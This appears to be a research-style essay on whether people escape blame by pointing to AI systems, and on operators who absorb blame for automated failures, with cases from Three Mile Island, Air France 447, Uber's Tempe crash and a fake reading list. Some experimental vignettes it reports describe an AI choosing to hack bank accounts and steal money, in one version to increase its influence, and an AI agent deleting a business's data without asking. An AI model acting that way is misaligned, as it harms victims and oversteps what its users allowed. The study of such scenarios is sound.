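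Kirchkamp and Strobel's computer also differed from a modern AI system. It copied human choices at a known rate, so nobody could think it had better judgment or blame it for an unexpected choice. They left unpredictable machines for later research.

In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could involve ChatGPT in the decision, but this made the experiment take much longer. ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% of participants involved it, and they gave significantly less than the others. In a control condition, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary program to isolate the effect of seeing the AI as an agent.

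People who planned to keep more money may have been the ones who involved ChatGPT. But participants the researchers classed as prosocial were more likely to involve it. Such people usually find selfishness harder to justify, so this fits the idea that they wanted relief from responsibility. Those who assigned the AI more responsibility were also more likely to use it. This is among the more direct evidence of people shifting responsibility to an AI, although participants might have assigned it responsibility afterwards to justify what they had done.

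### Delegating when there is nothing to gain

People may want to escape a decision even when they have no money at stake. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied this in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Each participant could direct a real donation either to a mosquito net for one child or to vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default, so participants had to switch to help the seven children. One choice in ten led to an actual donation in the first experiment, and participants' own pay did not depend on their choice.

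Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, some to another participant and others to an AI. Those who delegated would not learn the result. Significantly more people delegated to the AI than to another participant, whether the researchers described the choice as giving a donation or as destroying one.

The result is surprising because people usually say they do not want machines making moral decisions. In an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, which Kirchkamp and Strobel describe, participants had to delegate a decision affecting another person to either a human or a computer. Only 27% chose the computer, although its algorithm exactly matched human behaviour. Such a choice invites participants to compare the two, whereas Hüholt and Szech offered each participant only one delegate and told them almost nothing about how the AI worked.

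In the second experiment, Hüholt and Szech also asked participants to rate AI's ability to make moral decisions. Participants rated it more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. The researchers conclude that participants persuaded themselves to trust the AI to make it easier to hand over responsibility. The results support this interpretation, since being able to delegate should not change an honest estimate of what AI can do. But handing over a choice between two good charities is not misconduct, and a participant who felt unqualified to choose might have meant well. The study is better evidence that people use AI to avoid a difficult choice than that AI makes them behave worse.

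Other studies that Hüholt and Szech review suggest that the self-serving bias extends to actual wrongdoing. Dong and Bocian found that people assign more responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions than for other people's. Krügel and colleagues found that people don't correct a machine's decision when it benefits them. This matters for the claim "the AI drafted it, I only approved it", because someone who notices an error in their favor can benefit by leaving it in the draft.

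### When delegation does no harm

Some experiments have found that people behave no worse, or even better, when an artificial agent acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) studied a game in which group members must each give up some money to avert a loss for the whole group. Participants who acted through artificial agents cooperated more. One possible reason is that people who fix an agent's instructions in advance cannot change them out of fear or in retaliation partway through the game.

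In an experiment in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants could secretly let a language model make their decisions, and did so about 41% of the time. Yet people who might have been dealing with a hidden model did no worse than people who knew they were dealing with a human, with payoff indexes averaging 0.71 and 0.69 respectively. Participants also treated others about as generously when someone had delegated to the model as when the model had taken over at random.

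Participants in that experiment delegated by letting the model decide, whereas those in Köbis and colleagues' first two studies told a program how far to pursue their profit. The second arrangement is much easier to use selfishly, which may explain why secrecy alone did not make people behave worse. Ruth would be more tempted by an agent with a setting for how firmly to deal with Tom.

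## Do observers blame a person less when an AI was involved?

Blaming an AI system helps the person who used it only if other people then blame that person less. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center's plan for distributing COVID-19 vaccines gave early doses to only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians, although it included some administrators and remote workers. The centre's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports that protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks" but also carried signs reading "We don't trust them".

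Those doctors blamed both the person and the AI. Experimenters have tried to measure how much an AI's involvement reduces the blame on the person. They generally tell participants as a fact that an AI took part, so their results apply to true claims of AI involvement and to lies that everybody believes. People who doubt the claim may react quite differently.

### Compared with acting alone

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) used real money to test whether people punish a failure less when a machine caused it. They had 149 participants at a German university solve ten visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count, and the experimenters drew one of those answers at random. If it was correct, another participant earned extra money. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The algorithm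 made mistakes about as often as the participants did.

The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They decided in advance what to do for each combination of choice and result. The table gives the average reward in units.

| Group | Whose answer counted | Reward after success | Reward after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human delegate available | The chooser's own | 20.28 | 7.29 |
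| Human delegate available | The human delegate's | 20.94 | 8.26 |
| Machine delegate available | The chooser's own | 23.78 | 8.53 |
| Machine delegate available | The machine's | 27.00 | 12.96 |

Even after a failure, the average chooser got a reward, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. Choosers got 4.43 units (about 44 cents) more when the machine failed than when they failed themselves, a statistically significant difference. When a human delegate failed, they gained less than one unit, which chance could easily explain. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

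That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The researchers tested each group separately and did not report whether the machine's effect was larger than the human delegate's. Calculated roughly from their published p-values, the gap between the two effects is 3.5 units, with a standard error of about 2.7, so it could well be due to chance. Participants also gave 3.22 units more for using the machine when it succeeded. That difference was not significant either, but it could mean that some of them approved of using the machine regardless of the outcome.

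The choosers don't seem to have expected any leniency. Of those who could delegate to the machine, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, and chance could explain this difference too. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which was considerate.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, ran a larger experiment and preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. First, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offsetting charity. Some had read advice from a person or from GPT-4 recommending either the selfish or the generous option. Then a representative sample of 633 Americans judged choices of each kind. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point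 spent took three from the chooser.

On average, these evaluators spent 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice that followed no advice, 4.33 points when an AI had recommended it and 4.35 when a person had. The advice therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth, and whether it came from an AI or a person made no difference. The reduction saved the chooser only about 13 pence, and 155 of the 633 evaluators never punished anyone, so it is hard to say what would happen if a job were at stake.

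Good advice had the opposite effect. When a chooser had ignored a recommendation to be generous, evaluators spent 6.03 points if the recommendation came from an AI and 6.21 if it came from a person. An AI's involvement can make a person look worse. If Ruth's chat history showed that the chatbot had suggested sending Tom a kinder email, she would do better not to mention the chatbot.

In *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), which used scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, participants also held a biased decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed to the decision. The reduction was about the same as for a human adviser. Participants assigned less responsibility even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in such matters.

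*AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary case of someone disowning a message. Participants, 113 students according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*, held conversations through a messaging app that offered some of them AI-written replies. When a conversation went badly, those with the AI suggestions held the other person less responsible. The title reverses Elish's term, which describes a person who absorbs blame for a machine.

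### Compared with sharing the work with a colleague

A person who can blame an AI may be better off than one who can blame nobody, but worse off than one who can blame a human. Leib and colleagues also asked their evaluators to divide responsibility between the chooser and the adviser on a 100-point scale. After selfish advice, evaluators assigned 37.8 points to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI adviser, so choosers who had listened to an AI kept about two more points of responsibility.

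This small difference in responsibility did not carry over into punishment. Perhaps evaluators were unwilling to pay to punish over so fine a distinction. The responsibility scale also made them think about the adviser, whereas they could punish only the chooser. The researchers had not planned the responsibility analysis to test a hypothesis, so the difference needs confirming.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger difference in four studies with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation then blamed the team for an error. In some versions the team had discriminated against applicants or falsified their financial details, and in one it had put the wrong file numbers on the forms. The story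 didn't indicate which team member was at fault.

Participants divided responsibility between an employee and a human or AI partner on a 100-point scale. They gave the employee 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI. This held for minor and serious errors, and when participants imagined being the employee. In the fourth study, they gave themselves 45 points with a human partner and 56 with an AI, and gave an employee called Jo 55 and 64. They judged themselves more kindly than they judged Jo, but did not use the AI to avoid responsibility.

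Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as bound by its instructions, and so see the human as the one who could have acted otherwise. In the second study, the difference in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

Fairness between colleagues might explain some of the rest. When nobody knows which of two people made a mistake, it is fair to split the blame evenly, and participants may not have felt that they owed an AI the same treatment. The spread of their answers fits this idea. In the second study's more serious case, participants disagreed much more about how to divide blame between a human and an AI (a standard deviation of 23 points) than between two humans (11 points). A fair number of them probably gave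 the AI most of the blame.

The researchers did not preregister these studies, and all four used imaginary bank errors with no consequences for anyone. None of the studies included an employee who worked alone. The software still received 36 points, even though Jo received more points when working with it (64) than with a human partner (55).

### Who chose the harmful act

Blame also depends on what the person told the AI to do. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants variations on a story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts and steals money. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing another.

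When the user had asked the AI only to make money and the AI chose to hack, blame averaged 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. When the user had ordered the hacking, the figures were 87 and 47. In a third version, the AI also set its own goal, seeking money to increase its influence, and both ratings were nearly identical to those when it chose only the method. Participants seem to have assigned blame mostly according to who chose to commit the crime.

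The 37-point drop in the user's blame shows how much someone might gain by hiding an instruction. It also suggests that vague orders are safer to give than explicit ones. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, people cheated most when they could set a goal and leave the details to a program, and observers may be fairly lenient about that arrangement. However, the user in the story had an innocent goal, and the ratings might have been different if the user had hinted that the AI should not be too scrupulous.

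Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack. Participants gave the person 94 points of blame and the AI about 25. The AI got about half the blame that a human got for setting the same innocent goal for an AI that decided to hack. As in the bank-loan studies, people expected more from a human than from an AI in the same position.

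Blame also depended on how the software was described. In another version, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Telling participants about a developer who had skipped security tests also reduced blame for the user, but had little effect on blame for the AI. A user could exploit this by describing the system in detail and naming everyone who had worked on it. However, the groups were recruited separately, and those who read about the split system were older on average (45 versus 38), so the size of the drop is uncertain.

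A company could also make its AI seem more like a person. Psychologists call it *mind perception* when people see something as able to think and plan (agency) or to feel (experience). In Joo's first study, 180 participants read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled African Americans as gorillas, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

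In a second study, Joo tested whether perceiving a mind in an AI leads people to blame it, by giving some participants a more human-like AI. In one story, Joo named the system that decided who got vaccines "Tay" and described it as a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee, owned a dog and loved *Star Wars*. This time, participants rated each party separately. They blamed Tay more than they blamed an AI without a biography, but they did not blame the company or anyone else significantly less.

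The third study again asked participants to divide 100% of the blame, this time for an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Giving the AI a name and a liking for the guitar again increased its share and reduced the company's. Both results only just reached significance in one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the expected direction, although Joo had not predicted which party would receive less blame. Participants blamed the company more than the AI throughout.

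There is therefore decent evidence that people blame a human-like AI more, but only weak evidence that this protects the company. When shares of blame must add up to 100%, a larger share for the AI leaves less for the others. Joo also collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT made talking to AI systems common, and a biography may have less effect on people now.

### Why the findings differ

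Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing the person with different alternatives.

| Study | Alternative | What participants did | Could they assign blame to the AI? | Result for the person or company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Failing without a delegate | Changed the person's pay | No | 4.4 units better off |
| Leib and colleagues | Acting selfishly without advice | Paid to punish | No | Punished about a fifth less |
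| Leib and colleagues | Following a human's selfish advice | Divided responsibility | Yes | About 2 points more responsible |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Working with a human partner | Divided responsibility | Yes | 7 to 14 points more responsible |
| Carro and Lagnado | Ordering the crime explicitly | Rated each party separately | Yes | 37 points less blame |
| Joo | Using a less human-like AI | Divided responsibility or rated each party | Yes | Company blamed less only when shares had to total 100% |

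Observers seem to blame a person somewhat less when an AI was involved than when the person acted alone, but an AI probably reduces blame no more than another human would. Only Feier and colleagues found any sign that a machine reduces blame more than a human does, and they did not test that difference directly. The kind of decision may also matter. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed humans less than the systems, and an agricultural study in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision.

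Rating someone as responsible is also different from punishing them. Participants can give a rating at no cost, while Leib and colleagues' evaluators gave up their own money to punish. Where the two measures disagree, punishment is probably the better guide to the consequences a wrongdoer would face, though losing a few pence is a poor proxy for losing a career.

Participants in the two experiments with money could punish the person or nobody, but not the machine. Outside the laboratory, people have tried to punish machines. Feier and colleagues recount that after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, some Arizonans attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the accident. This looks like Danaher's retribution gap. A court cannot make the machine pay either, so jurors who blame it have to direct that blame elsewhere.

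### When jurors cannot assign fault to the AI

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where blame goes when an AI is involved. In their preregistered online experiment, 199 American mock jurors each judged two of four cases, producing 398 records. In one case, an AI had helped to produce a fake kidnapping call. In the others, an AI wrote a harmful weight-loss plan, an AI system leaked an author's confidential manuscript that an editor had given it, and an AI agent deleted a business's data.

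The jurors first learned a simplified legal test of fault. An action counted if a careful person would not have done it, if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable. They then worked through three steps:

1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that had deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself.
2. They learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided 100% among the other three.
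3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise them again.

In the first step, 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. Many of them did so in only one, so the AI received fault in 25% of the records. Jurors faulted it most often in the cases about the leaked manuscript (40%) and the deleted data (37%), and least often in the case about the weight-loss plan (10%).

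Jurors who blamed the AI disagreed about its relationship to the company. One treated it as something like an independent worker. This juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data without asking anyone, and did not want to blame the company separately because the company was not directly involved. Another juror treated the AI as the company's product and gave it a smaller share of the fault for the leak because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

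The second step shows what happened to the AI's share. Three jurors in the manuscript case first gave identical answers, then different ones.

| Answer | Author (victim) | Company (deployer) | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, step 1 | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, step 2 | 10% | 55% | 35% | None allowed |
| Juror B, step 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | None allowed |
| Juror C, step 2 | 25% | 30% | 45% | None allowed |

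Juror A moved the AI's entire 15% to the company. Nguyen and colleagues use this as their first benchmark and call any substantial departure from it towards the victim or user *blame leakage*. By this absolute measure, juror B leaked 8 points (2 to the author and 6 to the editor) and juror C leaked 25 (15 to the author and 10 to the editor). Juror C's total exceeds the AI's original 15 points because juror C also cut the company's share by 10.

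The absolute measure assumes that the company ought to answer for everything its AI does. One could reasonably think instead that the remaining parties should keep their original proportions, which means dividing each original share by the 85% that did not belong to the AI. The author's 10% becomes 11.8%, the company's 40% becomes 47.1% and the editor's 35% becomes 41.2%. Juror B's answers match these figures after rounding, so leakage is zero by this proportional measure. Juror C still gave the author 13.2 points and the editor 3.8 points too many, a leakage of about 17 points.

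If the author lost $100,000 and the law reduces compensation by the victim's own share of the fault, the author would be entitled to $90,000 under juror A's answer, $88,000 under juror B's and $75,000 under juror C's. The author can also lose money when jurors shift fault to the editor, if the editor has to pay that share and cannot afford it.

By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records (73%) where the AI had received some fault. It went to the user alone in 31 records, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%), excluding the two records where the AI had received all of the fault. The proportional figure is better evidence that jurors shifted blame towards particular people, because the absolute figure includes jurors like B who only kept their original balance.

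Even 27% may be too high. People sometimes change their minds when they answer a question twice, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still available. The researchers reminded jurors of their earlier answers, which rules out forgetting, but jurors could still have changed their minds, and Juror C seems to have reconsidered the whole case. The threshold for leakage was also low (one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger), so a small revision could count.

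The fault jurors assigned to the AI was only weakly correlated with how much agency (0.12) or experience (0.11) they saw in AI systems in general, and neither correlation differed significantly from zero. This is consistent with Joo's results, because Joo asked about the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems people use every day. A juror may think of a chatbot as a mindless tool and still blame an agent that deletes a company's files.

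Learning about the money in the third step rarely changed a verdict enough to matter. Some jurors learned of a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who is at least half at fault. Among these jurors, 10 of 258 records crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among the others.

The participants had university degrees and answered questions online, without hearing lawyers argue or debating the case with other jurors. In a trial, a company's lawyer might encourage jurors to see the AI as independent, while the victim's lawyer would remind them who built it. Real jurors also skip the first step, because the verdict form does not list the AI as a party. If some of them privately blame the AI, the percentages they assign to the people will already include its share, and nobody will be able to tell how much of the fault assigned to the victim was originally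 blame for the AI.

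## When does the blame fall on the worker nearest the machine?

If people cannot hold a machine responsible for a failure, they look for a human, and often the easiest one to find is the worker who was supposed to be watching the machine. A company can use this to excuse itself, by blaming an employee for what its machine did or for how its managers set the machine up. This is the reverse of what Ruth did when she blamed a machine for something she had done herself.

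The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this worker a *moral crumple zone*, a term she took from car design. The front of a car crumples in a crash so that the driver does not absorb the full force. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can end up protecting the technology in the same way. They take the moral and legal blame when the system fails, even though they had only limited control over what it did, and the technology keeps its reputation.

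Elish thinks blame can fall on the nearest worker by accident, partly because news coverage shapes opinion long before investigators finish. She also notes that "human error" usually means the operator's error, although errors by designers and managers are human errors too. Ordinary observers may also tend to blame the worker, since participants in the experiments on bank-loan errors blamed an employee more when the employee's partner was an AI.

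### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Water has to flow constantly through such a reactor to carry heat away from its core. At about 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off one of the plant's water circuits. The automation responded as designed, shutting down the reactor and starting backup pumps within seconds. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Water from the backup pumps could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

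No indicator in the control room showed the operators that the valves were closed. They also had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Amid many alarms, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps by hand. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

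Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". In May an Associated Press reporter opened a story by saying the operators had inadvertently made a small accident much worse because they could not tell what state the reactor was in. The reporter mentioned only at the end that the plant's design had made it especially hard to control.

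The presidential commission on the accident was more careful, but not entirely consistent. As Elish recounts, it found systemic problems and recommended that designers pay much more attention to how people interact with machines. But it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". That phrase could include the failures of managers, who had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor, but readers who had seen the headlines probably thought of the operators.

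Twenty years later, the journalist Mike Gray said in a television documentary that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had left the pumps alone. That may be true, but the accident would presumably also have been minor if the relief valve had closed, or if a gauge had shown the operators how little water there was. Gray added that the designers had thought of everything except what would happen if the operators intervened, which is a serious omission in the design of a control room.

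### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In this type of plane, the pilot's stick sends instructions to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers normally block any instruction that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. If the computers lose essential sensor readings, the plane switches to a mode called Alternate Law, which gives the pilots primary control and removes this protection.

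That night, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the plane entered Alternate Law. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his stick, apparently in panic, and soon a synthetic voice announced a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but he kept raising it.

The cockpit's design made the mistake hard to notice. Only one stick could control the plane at a time, and neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. At one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew it. The stall warning then became misleading. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and a stall began at about 10. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became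 valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze. All three pilots died, so none could answer the accusations that followed.

According to Elish, the French accident investigators found that the frozen tubes had started the chain of events but that the crew's responses ultimately led to the crash. They also cited the plane's feedback to the pilots and the crew's training. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. CNN reported in its headline that they "failed to react swiftly", and mentioned only in the second half of the story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

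Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 met that standard, so only the pilots could be said to have failed. Yet the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring an Airbus that flew itself, which prepared them poorly to take over. In 1986 an aviation expert had praised an earlier Airbus because its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". The industry treated automation as more capable than human pilots, but still expected them to outperform it when it failed.

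The French courts took much longer than the press to reach a conclusion. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision and held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each company the maximum of €225,000, a little under €1,000 for each person killed. Airbus (2026) has announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, so the conviction may not be final.

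Airways reports that the appeal court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by addressing known risks sooner. The court counted inadequate pilot training among those risks, so it treated the pilots' lack of skill as a failure by the companies. Holding the companies "solely" responsible probably goes too far as a moral judgement, because the pilots had a stall warning and were still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the emergency began, with enough height to recover. But the ruling is much closer to the evidence than the 2012 headlines were.

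Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician rapidly typed an incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The New York Times attributed a death to a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction unless patients complained of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the public had an explanation within two weeks.

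### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Headlines blamed Uber at first but blamed the driver within days, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). By then television stations were repeatedly showing a video of Vasquez looking down at her lap, and Tempe's police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault.

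The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

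The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if doing so would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. It sounded an alert with about 0.2 seconds left.

Vasquez's phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging app on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone. The NTSB calculated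 that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had removed other protections. The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash.

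Uber filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, in under a year the recordings showed that 18 drivers had broken the company's phone ban. Research consistently finds that people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. Uber therefore had good reason to expect that a lone driver would eventually stop paying attention.

The NTSB does not assign legal fault. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers among the contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on Uber, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, as quoted in Insurance Journal's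 *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She returned the rest of the case and recommended an expert analysis of the crash video, which she thought probably did not show events accurately.

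Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, but prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that a crash was "not a question of if but when" with only one person in the car.

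### The summer reading list

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed "Heat Index", a summer guide with a list of recommended books. The list credited Isabel Allende with *Tidewater* and Andy Weir with *The Last Algorithm*, but neither book exists. Ten of the 15 books were fake, according to Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes ‘Summer Reading List’ of Fake Books Created With AI*.

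Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had asked ChatGPT for recommendations for a guide and not checked them. According to *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025), he sent his first draft to King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicator that sells material to many newspapers. King Features apparently accepted the draft without substantive changes. Beres and Warzel found other errors in the guide, including a quotation from a Cornell food anthropologist who does not seem to exist.

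Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, reviewed the guide either. Victor Lim, a vice president there, admitted in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had wrongly assumed King Features would have an editorial process. Both newspapers nevertheless put their logos on the front page.

After readers noticed the fakes, the organisations shifted the blame. Lim said that the Sun-Times newsroom had neither created nor approved the content. The Inquirer's publisher pointed out that the content came from King Features. King Features blamed a freelancer who had used AI without disclosing it, despite a "strict policy" against creating content with AI, and ended its relationship with him, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*. The freelancer, Buscaglia, blamed himself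 rather than ChatGPT. "It's on me 100 percent," he wrote in an email to NPR, quoted by The Public's Radio.

This was honourable of him, but it lets the others off too easily. An editor who looked up two of the 15 titles at random would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. Like Uber's ban on phones, King Features' ban on AI was of little use if nobody there checked the work. The Sun-Times later accepted some responsibility. It did not charge subscribers for the edition, and it promised to label licensed material and hold that material to the paper's own journalistic standards, according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*.

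### When the worker really was at fault

Vasquez kept looking away from the road, and Buscaglia submitted recommendations he had not checked. One could object that calling people like them moral crumple zones gives careless workers a sophisticated way to blame the machine.

This objection is weak because Elish doesn't think that operators are innocent. She writes that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines cannot be. She complains that the blame stops at the operator. Proving that Vasquez was careless doesn't rule out that Uber was careless too.

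The objection shows that the term does not fit everyone who takes the blame for an automated system. Elish reserves it for people with limited control, and Buscaglia had almost complete control over what he submitted. He told Beres and Warzel that he freelanced late at night after a day job and had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. That helps explain his carelessness, but he could still have looked up the books. He is better described as a person at fault whose employers used him to deflect blame from themselves. Vasquez is a harder case, because she could have stopped the car but had no say in how Uber designed her job.

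A defender of the usual practice could also argue that somebody has to have final responsibility. American aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. A crew in an emergency needs to know who decides, and people who expect to answer for the result have a reason to pay attention.

But the threat of punishment does not make people much better at watching a machine for hours when they rarely have to intervene. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Elish reports that Google's self-driving car team decided it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a human in an emergency, and changed its approach.

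### A test of real control

It is fairer to judge the worker by whether they had the time, information, authority and skill to prevent the outcome. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, set out similar requirements for people who approve an AI agent's actions. Reviewers should know why the agent proposes an action and whether anyone can reverse it. They also need time to think and a way to refuse that the software cannot bypass. Without these, Medsker and Virmani warn, compulsory human review can become a "liability shield" for the organisation. The same danger applies to office reviews that exist only in name.

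Flight 447 shows why the test should include skill, since the pilots had the authority to lower the nose but little practice at flying the plane by hand. Each condition is necessary, as sixteen hours were of little use to the operators at Three Mile Island while their instruments misled them. The test should also consider what the person would have had if they had done the job properly. Otherwise Vasquez could use her lack of information as an excuse, even though she lacked it because she was not looking.

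| Person | Time | Information | Authority | Skill | Real control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators at Three Mile Island | Minutes at first, then hours | No, the instruments misled them | Over the pumps, but not over maintenance | Unclear | Little |
| Pilots of Flight 447 | About four minutes | Partly, but the stall warning became misleading | Yes | Doubtful | Partial |
| Rafaela Vasquez | Two to four seconds | Yes, if she had watched the road | Yes | Yes, though people do this kind of monitoring badly | Yes, but easily lost |
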